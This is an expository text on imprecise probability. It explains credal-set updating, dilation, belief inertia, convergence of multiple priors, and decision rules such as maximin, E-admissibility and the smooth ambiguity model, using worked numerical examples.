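Suppose a bag holds ten balls, of which either two or eight are black. The agent gives each possibility a weight of 1/2, draws two balls without replacing them, and finds that both are black. The chance of this was 1/45 with two black balls in the bag (2/10 × 1/9) and 28/45 with eight, so the weights become 1/29 and 28/29. Removing two black balls also changes the chance that the third ball is black, to 0 under the first hypothesis and 6/8 under the second. Averaging with the new weights gives 28/29 × 6/8, or 72.4 per cent.

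### Conditioning every member of the set

The generalized Bayes rule updates a credal set by conditioning every distribution in it on the evidence:

C_E = {p(· | E) : p in C and p(E) > 0}.

The new lower expectation of a gamble is its smallest expected value across these conditional distributions. If E's lower probability is above zero, this is also the most the agent would agree beforehand to pay for the gamble in a deal that is called off if E doesn't happen.

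*Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) proposes axioms for changing a set of distributions in response to evidence. One axiom requires that updating the set be equivalent to updating each member separately and collecting the results. Another requires that learning B and then C have the same effect as learning both together, so the order of the evidence cannot matter. The generalized Bayes rule satisfies both.

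However, the rule does not compare how well the members predicted the evidence. An agent with no grounds for weighting the two bags could use their convex hull, which contains mixtures with every weight from 0 to 1. Before the draws, the chance that any given ball is black ranges from 20 to 80 per cent. After two black balls, the chance that the third is black ranges from 0 to 75 per cent. The bottom of the range comes from the two-black hypothesis, even though the draws were 28 times less likely under it than under the other hypothesis. Only a third black ball would rule out the two-black hypothesis, and the chance that the fourth is black would then be exactly 5/7.

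The data affect the mixtures inside the set. In a mixture that started with a weight of 0.1 on the eight-black bag, that weight is now about 0.76. But the hull also contains mixtures whose starting weight was arbitrarily close to zero, and these keep the lower end of the range low. If the agent had allowed only weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the range for a third black ball would be 56.8 to 74.7 per cent. The infra-Bayesian update deals with the problem differently, by recording how much probability each member assigned to the evidence.

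### Dilation

Evidence can also make a credal set less informative. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and Y is an event that has nothing to do with the coin and about which the agent knows nothing. Y has an unknown probability q, and the credal set contains every value of q from 0 to 1. A reliable witness who knows both outcomes then reports that the coin landed heads exactly when Y holds. This is true if the coin landed heads and Y holds, which has probability q/2, or if it landed tails and Y does not hold, which has probability (1 − q)/2. The report therefore has probability 1/2 for every q, and

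P(heads | report) = (q/2)/(1/2) = q.

The probability of heads widens from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the witness gives the opposite report, the probability becomes 1 − q, which has the same range. The interval widens whichever report the witness gives, which is called dilation. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on q stays at 1/2, because the report is equally likely for every q and so the average of q is still 1/2. If the prior's average were 0.9, the report would raise the probability of heads to 0.9.

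Dilation can make free information harmful by the agent's own standards. Suppose the agent follows the maximin rule and can buy a $1 bet on heads for 40 cents. Without a report, the bet has an expected gain of 10 cents under every member of the set. After either report, its lower expectation is a loss of 40 cents, so the agent refuses it and gains nothing. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good's Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. In the same kind of example, an agent makes a plan and later prefers a different choice.

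In 1993, Seidenfeld and Wasserman characterized the sets that are prone to dilation in terms of the dependence between the event and the evidence. Suppose an observation R widens the range of probabilities for an event A at both ends. The distribution at the new lower end gives A less probability after R is observed than any member did before, so R counts against A under that distribution. R counts in favour of A under the distribution at the new upper end. Since the set is convex, it contains all the averages of these two distributions, and the dependence passes through zero somewhere between them. A convex set can therefore dilate in this way only if one of its members treats A and R as independent, while others link them in opposite directions.

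Dilation is certain if the members at each end of the old range disagree among themselves in this way. In the coin example, every member gives heads a probability of 1/2, so every member is at both ends. The report raises the probability of heads when q is above 1/2 and lowers it when q is below 1/2. The agent is sure that the coin and Y are independent, but the coin and the report are independent only when q is exactly 1/2.

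The effect also occurs with less contrived evidence. Take a contamination set around the distribution for two independent fair coins, with ε = 0.2. The first coin's chance of heads ranges from 40 to 60 per cent. If the agent sees the second coin land, this range widens to between 33.3 and 66.7 per cent, whichever side came up. After the agent watched ten other coins, it would be about 0.2 to 99.8 per cent. Any exact sequence of ten tosses has a chance of less than one in a thousand under the central distribution, so the 20 per cent the agent left open can dominate the calculation. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation can also appear asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models, and characterizes its rate. An analyst who is sure that the coins are unrelated can prevent this by making them independent under every member of the set.

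Evidence cannot have the opposite effect to dilation, with the new range strictly inside the old one whatever is observed, at least if there are finitely many possible observations. Each member's present probability for an event is a weighted average of the probabilities it may have later, so the lowest member's probability must stay the same or fall after at least one outcome. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives more general conditions under which the generalized Bayes rule cannot produce this narrowing, and cites dilation as a reason to study other updating rules.

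### The complaint about dilation and the replies

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows that credal sets are a defective account of belief. The witness's report seems to have no bearing on a fair coin, yet the agent knows in advance that its probability for heads will range from 0 to 1 after either report. According to Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, someone who knows what their better-informed future opinion will be should hold it now. The agent would then have to start with a range of 0 to 1 for heads, even though it knows the coin is fair.

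The report would prove heads to someone certain of Y, and tails to someone certain that Y is false. An agent who can rule out neither opinion therefore has no grounds for calling the report irrelevant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley compares the agent to a group of people with different precise opinions about Y. They all give heads a probability of 1/2 before the report and disagree afterwards, though none of them has reasoned badly.

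Joyce and Bradley answer the argument from reflection by distinguishing the set of probability distributions from the interval of probabilities it gives to heads. Every distribution in the set gives heads the same probability as Y after the first report, and the same probability as not-Y after the opposite report. The two intervals are equal but the sets are different, so the agent has no single future opinion to adopt in advance. The difference can affect bets, since a $1 bet on heads together with a $1 bet against Y pays exactly $1 after the first report, but either $2 or nothing after the opposite one. This reply is weaker for an agent who can bet only on heads, because the agent knows it will refuse that bet after either report.

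Some problems with updating arise even without sets of probability distributions. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern consider an agent who assigns no numerical probabilities and only judges whether one proposition is at least as likely as another. The agent knows that one coin is fair, so it ranks heads and tails equally. A second coin has a black side and a grey side, and the agent doesn't compare them because it knows nothing about the coin's bias. It then learns that the fair coin landed heads if and only if the other landed black. It can keep ranking heads and tails equally only if it already ranked "heads and black" equally with "tails and grey".

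This leads to a contradiction. Adding "heads and grey" to both sides makes heads as likely as grey, and adding "tails and black" makes black as likely as tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely, black and grey must be too, but the agent declined to compare them. The agent must therefore lose its opinion about the fair coin. Eva and Stern conclude that avoiding this requires setting aside the known chances of the fair coin, ranking black and grey after all, or making an exception to the reflection principle. They do not choose among these options.

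A Bayesian will rank black and grey and have no further difficulty, so the argument defends credal sets only against critics who accept that an agent may suspend judgement. It also leaves some dilation unexplained. If the agent knows only that the first coin favours heads, a credal set can still dilate to the whole range. Eva and Stern show that an agent with purely comparative judgements can instead keep its view that heads is more likely. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) takes another approach, adding further layers of confidence above the credal set. Ordinary confidences derived from the highest layer then effectively do not dilate, though this answer relies partly on a conjecture.

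### Belief inertia

The range of probabilities in a credal set can also stay the same however much data is collected, a problem known as belief inertia. The usual example is a coin of unknown bias and the family of Beta priors, which are the Dirichlet priors for two outcomes. Each prior works like α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails, and the set contains one for every pair of positive numbers α and β. Before the first toss, the probability of heads ranges over (0, 1), which excludes the endpoints. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range is still (0, 1). The prior with α = 4,009 and β = 1 started at 4,009/4,010, or 99.98 per cent, and has come down only to 4,509/5,010, or 90 per cent. Every probability that started above 50 per cent has moved towards it, but the set also contains priors extreme enough that their probabilities are still arbitrarily close to 1.

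Joyce accepts this result. In his view, someone who knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how tosses should change their opinion. He mentions that one might avoid the result by excluding priors whose first prediction is too extreme and priors that rule out a whole interval of biases. Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that these restrictions are not enough. Suppose they limit the first prediction to between 10 and 90 per cent. A prior worth 8,750 imaginary tosses, 89 per cent of them heads, satisfies both restrictions and still gives heads a probability of 85 per cent after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Whatever the data, a strong enough prior can give any probability between 10 and 90 per cent.

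To make learning possible, the limit has to be on the prior's strength, α + β. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of α to β, but that is another limit on the first prediction, so his theorem applies to it. If the strength is at most S, the range of predictions is the same as in the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = S, and its width shrinks towards zero as the tosses accumulate. With S = 100, the range after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is 45.5 to 54.5 per cent.

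The drawback of capping how many imaginary tosses a prior can count for is that the agent must decide how fast to learn before it has any evidence. After seven heads in seven tosses, a cap of 2 gives a range of 77.8 to 100 per cent for the probability of heads on the next toss, and a cap of 100 gives 6.5 to 100 per cent. The lower cap excludes reasonable opinions along with stubborn ones. Someone who has handled many ordinary coins might well treat that experience as fifty imaginary heads and fifty imaginary tails, and after the seven heads would put the probability of another at only 53 per cent.

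Vallinder argues that if evidence alone determines which distributions belong in the set, inertia affects far more than beliefs about coins. Before there is any evidence, the set must contain almost every distribution. Most of the accepted constraints are conditional. For example, rain must have a probability of 0.3 if its objective chance is 0.3, but this doesn't constrain how likely that chance is. Even inferring that a coin is fair from its symmetry depends on physical theories whose probabilities are unconstrained. Every proposition that could be true or false therefore starts with the widest possible range of probabilities, and keeps it unless the evidence logically settles whether the proposition is true.

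Vallinder has a reply to defenders who object that a precise Bayesian could have stubborn priors too: a precise Bayesian may avoid them, whereas this version of the theory requires the agent to include them. Any single Beta prior will also approach the right answer eventually, but the range of the whole set never narrows. His argument is strong against those who adopt credal sets to avoid ever going beyond the evidence. It has little force against Walley, who regarded a completely uninformative set as a trivial model that one should not expect to be useful, and recommended nearly uninformative sets instead.

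### Discarding members that predicted badly

Another remedy is to use the evidence to remove distributions from the set. Under the maximum-likelihood rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions those. They showed that for a broad class of beliefs this is equivalent to Dempster's rule, which critics of the generalized Bayes rule often propose in its place. Dempster's rule calculates the new upper probability of A, given evidence E, by dividing the upper probability of "A and E" by the upper probability of E. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares the generalized Bayes rule, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule.

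An agent who uses the maximum-likelihood rule learns quickly, and sometimes becomes certain on too little evidence. Suppose someone draws a ball from the three-colour urn and announces only that it is not yellow. If b is the chance of black, this result had probability 1/3 + b, which is highest when the urn has no yellow balls. The agent therefore becomes certain that all sixty balls of unknown colour are black, and puts the chance that the drawn ball is red at exactly 1/3. The generalized Bayes rule gives a range of 1/3 to 1 for that chance, and a Bayesian with a uniform prior on b puts it at 1/2.

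The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2007) used a less drastic rule, a likelihood threshold, which keeps every candidate whose likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the highest. A fraction of 1 gives the maximum-likelihood rule, and a fraction close to 0 approximates the generalized Bayes rule. The methods compare as follows for the bag of ten balls after two black draws.

| Method | Chance that the third ball is black |
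|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture, equal weights | 72.4% |
| Generalized Bayes, every weight allowed | 0% to 75% |
| Generalized Bayes, weights from 0.1 to 0.9 | 56.8% to 74.7% |
| Threshold at half the highest likelihood, every weight allowed | 72.2% to 75% |
| Threshold at one twentieth, every weight allowed | 22.2% to 75% |
| Maximum likelihood | 75% |

Vallinder notes that a threshold with a fixed minimum probability can leave the set empty. Any exact record of a thousand tosses is extremely improbable under most hypotheses, so a fixed minimum could remove them all. He also objects that the order of the evidence can affect the result. A relative threshold avoids the empty set but can still depend on order if the agent applies it after every observation. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent discards a candidate whose likelihood is less than a third of the other's.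 If the agent sees a head and then a tail, the head eliminates 0.2 and the tail cannot restore it. In the reverse order, only 0.2 survives. If the agent instead returns to the original set and applies the threshold to the whole record, both candidates survive in either order, but the agent has to remember the ones it rejected.

Likelihood rules remedy belief inertia, but not dilation in general. In the fair-coin example, the witness's report has probability 1/2 under every distribution in the set, whatever the value of q. So the maximum-likelihood rule and every relative threshold keep the whole set, and the probability of heads still widens to the range from 0 to 1.

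### When the set shrinks to the truth

With enough data, a set of priors often leads to the same predictions as a single prior. Updating multiplies the ratio of any two hypotheses' weights by the ratio of their likelihoods. If the priors in the set start with ratios between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1, the updated ratios still differ by at most a factor of 81. The likelihood ratio usually grows exponentially with the amount of data, which makes this factor negligible.

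Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, consider a finite list of models and a compact (closed and bounded) set of priors. Every prior gives every model a positive weight, so compactness keeps the weights from coming arbitrarily close to zero. All the priors come to agree if one model's likelihood eventually becomes far larger than the others. This happens with probability 1 if a single model is closest to the true process, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the problem is realizable and the agent keeps drawing, with replacement, from the same urn, that model is the true one, and both the Bayesian mixture and the set of priors converge to it.

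The priors can also converge on a false prediction. In an example from Marinacci and Massari, an agent believes that either 1/3 or 2/3 of the balls in an urn are white, when the true proportion is 3/5. After 100 draws with 60 white balls, the likelihood of the 2/3 hypothesis is about a million times that of the 1/3 hypothesis. Every prior in the set, once updated, then gives white a probability of almost exactly 66.7 per cent. An agent following the maximin rule would prefer a $1 bet on white to a sure 65 cents, although the bet pays only 60 cents on average. Massari (2020), in *Ambiguity, Robust Statistics, and Raiffa's Critique*, proves that such errors can persist. Cautious agents with multiple priors are more robust to misspecification than a standard Bayesian, but in some misspecified problems they keep choosing ambiguous bets over risky ones with a strictly higher average payoff.

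Disagreement persists when the data never permanently favour one model. Suppose the draws from the urn alternate between white and red, and the agent has two priors, which give the 2/3 hypothesis weights of 1/2 and 3/4. After every even number of draws the two models have equal likelihoods, so the weights return to their starting values and the priors predict white with probabilities of 50 and 58.3 per cent. If draws are random and exactly half the balls are white, the likelihoods also keep returning to equality, though at irregular intervals. Marinacci and Massari note that exact ties are rare among simple models of independent draws, but they hesitate to call persistent ambiguity rare, because decades of stock market data have not singled out one model of returns.

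The data may also never bear on the point on which the models differ. In another of their examples, both models assign a probability of 1/2 to colour a but disagree about b and c, and every draw is a. Two priors that put weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on the model that favours b will keep giving b probabilities of 20 and 30 per cent. This disagreement matters to the agent only if someone offers a bet on b.

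Economists have also built models to explain why people might remain averse to ambiguity even after much experience. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* does so with priors that must pass a plausibility test based on the data. The model is meant to account for experiments in which violations of Savage's sure-thing principle did not disappear with learning.

All these results concern a set of priors over models that each make precise predictions. A credal set can instead represent the hypothesis that the chance of heads on every toss is between 0.2 and 0.8 and may change from toss to toss in any way. The generalized Bayes rule then gives the same range for the next toss after any record. This is correct if the hypothesis is true, because the earlier tosses place no further limit on the next one. But the range also stays the same after 950 heads in 1,000 tosses,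 a record that should make the agent doubt the hypothesis. To register that doubt, the agent needs alternative hypotheses and a way to score how well each hypothesis predicted the data.

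## Choosing an act

An agent with a single distribution chooses the act with the highest expected utility. An agent with a credal set needs a rule for comparing ranges of expected values. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, which can disagree even about a simple decision.

Suppose an event E has probability p between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent must choose one of three acts. Act A pays $10 if E happens and nothing otherwise. Act B pays $4 for certain. Act C pays $9 if E does not happen and nothing otherwise. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the expected value of A is 10p and that of C is 9(1 − p).

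| Act | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Value under a uniform prior on p | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.00 | $6.00 | $4.50 | $3.30 |
| B | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $2.30 |
| C | $3.60 | $6.30 | $4.95 | $2.40 |

### Rules that select one act

The maximin rule selects B, which has the highest lower expectation. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) describes the rule as the best way to play a game against nature, if nature chooses the distribution that minimizes the agent's expected gain.

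A Bayesian with a uniform prior on p chooses C. Only the prior's mean matters, because all three expected values are linear in p. C is best if the mean is below 9/19 (about 0.474), and A is best if it is above. No prior on this range makes B the best act.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes both ends of the range into account:

H(f) = αL(f) + (1 − α)U(f).

The Hurwicz rule is the maximin rule when α = 1 and the maximax rule, which chooses the act with the highest upper expectation, when α = 0. In the example, the agent chooses B if α is above 23/27 (about 0.85) and C otherwise. At α = 1/2 the three values are the same as under the uniform prior, since 0.45 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.6. But the Hurwicz rule does not always match a prior. If an agent with α = 1/2 knows nothing about which of three colours will be drawn, the agent values a $1 bet on each colour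 at 50 cents, although no probability distribution gives three mutually exclusive events a probability of 1/2 each.

Minimax regret, which Savage discussed in 1954, compares each act's expected payoff with that of an agent who knows p. If p is 0.3, that agent would choose C and expect $6.30, so the regret is $3.30 for A and $2.30 for B. If p is 0.6, the agent would choose A and expect $6, so the regret is $2 for B and $2.40 for C. B has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule also selects B.

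Under the regret rule, unlike the maximin and Hurwicz rules, the ranking of two acts can depend on whether a third is available. Without A, the largest regret for C would be only 40 cents, and the agent would choose C over B. Adding A makes the agent switch from C to B. A critic can object that the offer of A gives no new information about B or C. A defender can reply that it changes how much the agent might miss, which is what the rule is meant to limit.

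### Rules that eliminate acts

Other rules only remove acts from consideration. Under E-admissibility, Levi's rule, an act stays if it is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. A is best when p is at least 9/19, and C is best when p is at most 9/19. At 9/19 both are worth about $4.74, so B is never best. An agent using E-admissibility keeps A and C and rejects B, the act that the maximin rule selects.

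Walley's rule, maximality, compares acts in pairs. The agent rejects f if some other act g has a higher expected value under every distribution, that is, if L(g − f) > 0. The agent would then pay to exchange f for g. Replacing B with A changes the expected value by between −$1 and $2, replacing B with C changes it by between −$0.40 and $2.30, and replacing C with A changes it by between −$3.30 and $2.40. No act has a higher expected value than another for every p, so all three remain.

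Under interval dominance, the agent rejects an act only if its upper expectation is below another act's lower expectation. All three acts again remain, because none has an upper expectation below $4. The rule allows some obvious mistakes. Suppose act D is the same as A with a 50-cent fee. Its expected value ranges from $2.50 to $5.50, so the agent keeps it. An agent using maximality rejects D, because A is 50 cents better for every p.

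Every E-admissible act is maximal, provided the credal set is closed. Every maximal act survives interval dominance. A maximin choice is also always maximal, but it need not be E-admissible, as B shows. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reduce to maximizing expected utility when the credal set has only one member.

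Bradley argues in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* that a rule that leaves several acts open may be all that rationality can offer under severe uncertainty, and that trying to find the optimal act from weak evidence can lead to bad decisions. The agent still has to choose, and could use the maximin rule to decide between the E-admissible acts, which would favor C over A. But this combined rule also depends on the menu. If only B and C were available, both would be E-admissible, since B is better when p is above 5/9, and the agent would choose B. Adding A makes the agent switch from B to C, the reverse of the switch under minimax regret.

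### Randomizing between acts

The agent can do better than B if it can randomize. Suppose it plays A with probability 9/19 and C with probability 10/19. Its expected payoff is 9/19 × $10 if E happens and 10/19 × $9 if it doesn't. Both equal $90/19, or about $4.74, so the agent expects that amount for every value of p.

The maximin agent therefore prefers this mixture to B. An agent using maximality now rejects B too, because the mixture is worth 74 cents more under every distribution. An agent using minimax regret also stops favouring B, since playing A with probability 8/19 and C otherwise limits the expected regret to about $1.39.

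The guarantee holds only if p does not depend on the result of the randomization. An opponent who saw the result first could set p to 0.3 whenever the agent played A and to 0.6 whenever it played C. The mixture would then be worth only $3.32, and the agent would do better with B.

The number 9/19 also has a second role. For each p, consider how much the best available act is worth. This is $6.30 at p = 0.3 and $6 at p = 0.6, and it is lowest at p = 9/19, where A and C are both worth $4.74. Statisticians call the distribution that minimizes the value of the best act the least favourable distribution. (The mixing probability is also 9/19 only because each of A and C pays nothing in the state where the other pays.)

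The best guarantee and the value under the least favourable distribution are equal by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for two-player games in 1928. In the version needed here, there are finitely many states and acts, the agent can mix the acts in any proportions, and the credal set C is nonempty, closed and convex. The distribution must not depend on the result of the randomization. If m stands for a mixture of acts, then

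max over m of (min over p in C of E_p(m)) = min over p in C of (max over m of E_p(m)).

Let V be this common value, m* a maximin mixture, and p* a least favourable distribution. The mixture m* has an expected utility of at least V under every member of C, including p*. By the definition of p*, no mixture can have an expected utility above V under p*, so m* attains exactly V there, which is the maximum. A maximin choice with randomization is therefore a Bayes choice against the least favourable distribution, meaning that it maximizes expected utility under that distribution.

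The theorem fails without randomization. The best guarantee from a single act is $4, but the best act under the least favourable distribution is worth $4.74. The theorem also fails if the set is not convex. If the set contained only p = 0.3 and p = 0.6, the best act under either one would be worth at least $6, but no mixture could guarantee more than $4.74. The convex set also contains the values of p between these two, including the one under which the maximin choice is best.

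Randomizing does not always help. If p could only be between 0.3 and 0.45, C would be the best act at every value of p in that range and would guarantee $4.95 without randomizing. Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer, in *Decision Theory Meets Linear Optimization Beyond Computation*, use linear programming to find least favourable distributions and characterize when randomizing helps a maximin agent.

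The theorem also explains why maximality allowed B but E-admissibility ruled it out. If an act is maximal among all possible mixtures, applying the theorem to the differences between it and the other acts shows that it is best under some distribution in the set. The two rules therefore allow the same acts under the theorem's conditions.

### Whether maximin is Bayesian after all

The least favourable distribution depends on the payoffs as well as on what the agent knows about E, so the maximin rule is not simply a Bayesian method with a cautious prior, although the minimax theorem could suggest that it is. For a single decision, an observer who sees only the agent's choice cannot rule out that the agent is using such a prior.

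Suppose A's prize rises from $10 to $20. The least favourable value of p falls from 0.474 to 9/29 (about 0.31), although nobody has learned anything about E. If C's prize instead rises from $9 to $18, the least favourable value is 0.6, and the agent chooses C without randomizing. A Bayesian with the uniform prior gives E a probability of 0.45 in all three decisions. No single prior is least favourable for all three, even if the agent is offered them on the same afternoon.

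Even within one decision, the least favourable distribution doesn't always determine what the agent does. At p = 9/19, A, C and every mixture of them have the same expected value, so a Bayesian could choose any of them. Only one mixture guarantees $4.74, while choosing A by itself guarantees only $3. To find the right mixture, the agent must consider the rest of the credal set.

The theorem is more useful for calculating a maximin choice and for rebutting the claim that maximin agents waste money. If these agents can randomize, no alternative is better than their choice under every distribution they consider possible. Conversely, a Bayesian is a maximin agent whose credal set contains only the Bayesian mixture.

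### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. In their framework, which comes from the economists Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, an act assigns each state a lottery with known odds. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries separately in each state. There are six axioms:

- **Weak order:** the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
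- **Certainty independence:** the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for every h that gives the same lottery in all states.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- **Monotonicity:** if f is at least as good as g in every state, f is at least as good as g.
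- **Uncertainty aversion:** if the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy:** the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

The standard independence axiom, which takes the place of Savage's sure-thing principle in this framework, allows h to be any act. A maximin agent violates it. In the example, the agent prefers C to A because C's lower expectation is $3.60 and A's is $3. A half-and-half mixture of A and C has an expected payoff of $5 if E happens and $4.50 otherwise, so its lower expectation is $4.65. Mixing C with itself leaves its lower expectation at $3.60, so mixing both acts with C reverses the preference.

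The reversal occurs because A and C hedge each other. Mixing with a constant act provides no hedge, so it preserves the ranking. An equal mix of A and B is worth $3.50, and an equal mix of C and B is worth $3.80.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working paper for their later article, argue that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences when acts are mixed with a constant. They also object that the standard independence axiom ignores hedging. A Bayesian can reply that a mixture with known odds will deliver one of the two acts, and that mixing improves neither. This reply is strongest if the agent learns which act it will get before the state is settled. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, the lottery takes place after the state is settled,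 so the hedge protects the agent in both states.

The proof starts with constant acts, where the axioms reduce to those of ordinary expected utility and give a utility function. Every other act f then has a value I(f), the utility of the constant act that the agent considers equally good. Certainty independence implies that adding a constant to an act's utility in every state raises I by the same constant, and that doubling the utilities doubles I. Uncertainty aversion implies that I(f + g) ≥ I(f) + I(g). A separation theorem then shows that any monotonic function with these properties is the minimum expected value over a closed convex set of distributions. Walley's coherent buying prices have the same form, though Gilboa and Schmeidler start from preferences instead of prices.

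In 2000, Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren obtained the maximin rule for Savage's kind of acts, whose outcomes are not lotteries. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is also relevant to an older statistical rule. In 1950, Abraham Wald recommended a minimax solution when a prior doesn't exist or the experimenter doesn't know it. Wald minimized the largest expected loss, which is the same as maximizing the lowest expected reward. The theorem doesn't support minimax regret.

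The axioms do not determine where the set comes from or require a rational agent's set to contain more than one distribution. An agent can satisfy all six axioms and the standard independence axiom, in which case its set contains a single distribution. The case for maximin therefore depends on whether it is reasonable to value a hedge against unknown odds.

### Keeping a prior without averaging it away

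An agent can also value hedges while still having a prior. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed that the agent calculate an act's expected utility under each candidate distribution, apply an increasing function φ to the results, and only then average. With candidates p₁, …, pₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, the value of an act f is

V(f) = w₁φ(E_p₁(u(f))) + … + wₙφ(E_pₙ(u(f))).

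If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to expected utility under the Bayesian mixture. If φ is concave, rising less and less steeply, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies between the candidates. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, by analogy with risk aversion, which a concave u represents.

Klibanoff and colleagues showed that φ(x) = −e^(−kx), with k > 0, represents an agent whose attitude to ambiguity does not change when the same amount of utility is added to every act in every state. With a uniform prior on p and k = 1, the agent in the example values A as much as a sure $4.15 and C as much as a sure $4.66, so it still chooses C over B. But it prefers the mixture worth $4.74 for every p, whereas a Bayesian would still choose C, valuing it at $4.95. When k is above about 7.5, the agent prefers B to both A and C. As k grows without limit, the values of A and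 C fall towards their lower expectations, $3 and $3.60, and the maximin rule is the limiting case.

The smooth model differs from maximin at small stakes. A maximin agent would pay at most 30 per cent of the prize for a bet on E and sell the bet for no less than 60 per cent, however small the prize. With k = 1, the smooth agent would buy act A for up to $4.15 and sell it for $4.85 or more. For a 10-cent prize, both prices are within a hundredth of a cent of 4.5 cents, the Bayesian price. The gap nearly disappears at small stakes because φ has no kinks, which also makes the model easier to use in economic calculations.

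The main argument for the model is that it separates beliefs from tastes. The weights represent what the agent believes about the candidates, and φ represents how much it dislikes ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues argue that the credal set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem mixes the two. If one agent has a wider set than another, it may have less information or may be more cautious. An economist therefore cannot tell how much to widen one party's set when studying how a contract would change if that party became more cautious but had the same information.

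The model's weights are a prior, which is a problem for anyone who adopted a credal set because they had no grounds for a prior. Weights that give the same average p can also lead to different choices. If the agent puts half its weight on p = 0.3 and half on p = 0.6, the average is still 0.45, but the agent now prefers B to C once k is above about 1.7, compared with 7.5 under the uniform prior.

Ordinary choices may not reveal the weights and φ separately. If φ is a straight line, for example, any two priors with the same average lead to the same choices. Klibanoff and colleagues solved this by also considering bets on which candidate distribution is correct, and assumed the agent evaluates those bets by expected utility. Epstein (2010) objected to this assumption in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, using an experiment with two urns.

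The first urn holds three balls, one labelled r and the others labelled b or g in an unknown combination. A draw from it determines the contents of the second urn. If the label is r, the second urn gets one red, one blue and one green ball. If it is b, the urn gets one red and two blue balls, and if it is g, one red and two green. A bet on the label is therefore a bet on the correct distribution for the second urn. The agent knows even less about the labels than about the colours, but according to Epstein the model forces the agent to be neutral about ambiguity when betting on the label.

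Epstein also considered a case in which the first urn holds ninety balls, thirty of them labelled r, and the agent learns that it contains at least twenty of each of the other labels. The bet on blue should become more attractive, because its odds are less ambiguous. But b and g are still symmetrical, so in Epstein's version of the model the weights stay the same and only a change in φ can explain the new preference. If φ can change with information, economists cannot measure it in an experiment with urns and then use it to study financial markets.

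Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that Epstein had left part of the agent's information out of the model. They gave the first urn six balls, two labelled r, and treated each of its five possible compositions as a separate candidate. The chance of drawing b then ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of drawing blue ranges from 1/9 to 5/9. An agent with a concave φ and symmetrical weights prefers the bets with known odds to both of these, more strongly when the bet is on a label. If it learns that at least one ball has each label, it discards the two most extreme compositions and φ stays the same.

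This answers Epstein's examples when there is a real first urn. But Epstein had anticipated this reply and objected that if the first urn exists only in the agent's mind, no observation could refute the assumption about bets on distributions. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that experiments with physical urns can still test the assumption, and that one should not reject a model because some of its implications cannot be tested in a particular setting. That is a fair defence of the model as a theory. But an economist studying share prices cannot see which distributions investors have in mind, so any estimate of φ will depend on a guess about them.

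Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the smooth model from preferences over Anscombe-Aumann acts. They also studied the special case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true distribution.

The smooth and maximin models also differ on diversification. Suppose two unrelated events each have a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent can split act A's $10 prize into a $5 bet on each event. The maximin value stays at $3, because both probabilities could be 0.3. A smooth agent with k = 1 and independent uniform priors values the pair at $4.32, compared with $4.15 for the single bet. If one opponent controls both events, the maximin agent is right to see no benefit in splitting. Otherwise the smooth agent's preference seems more natural, provided the agent has grounds for treating the two probabilities as independent.

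### Whether maximin is too pessimistic

The most common objection to the maximin rule is that it judges each act only by the least favorable distribution. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if some event happens, and the event's probability is between 0.05 and 0.6. The expected gain is positive at every probability above 0.1 and reaches $5 at 0.6. A maximin agent refuses the bet because it has an expected loss of 50 cents at a probability of 0.05.

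This caution is reasonable if an opponent chooses the probability, but most decisions have no such opponent. A defender can reply, as with the three-colour urn, that the agent only wants a guarantee. In the first example, the guarantee is fairly cheap for an agent who can randomize. Compared with C, the mixture earns 21 cents less if p is 0.45 and $1.14 more if p is 0.6. But it earns $1.56 less if p is 0.3, so the guarantee is worth the money only to someone who cares more about the bad cases.

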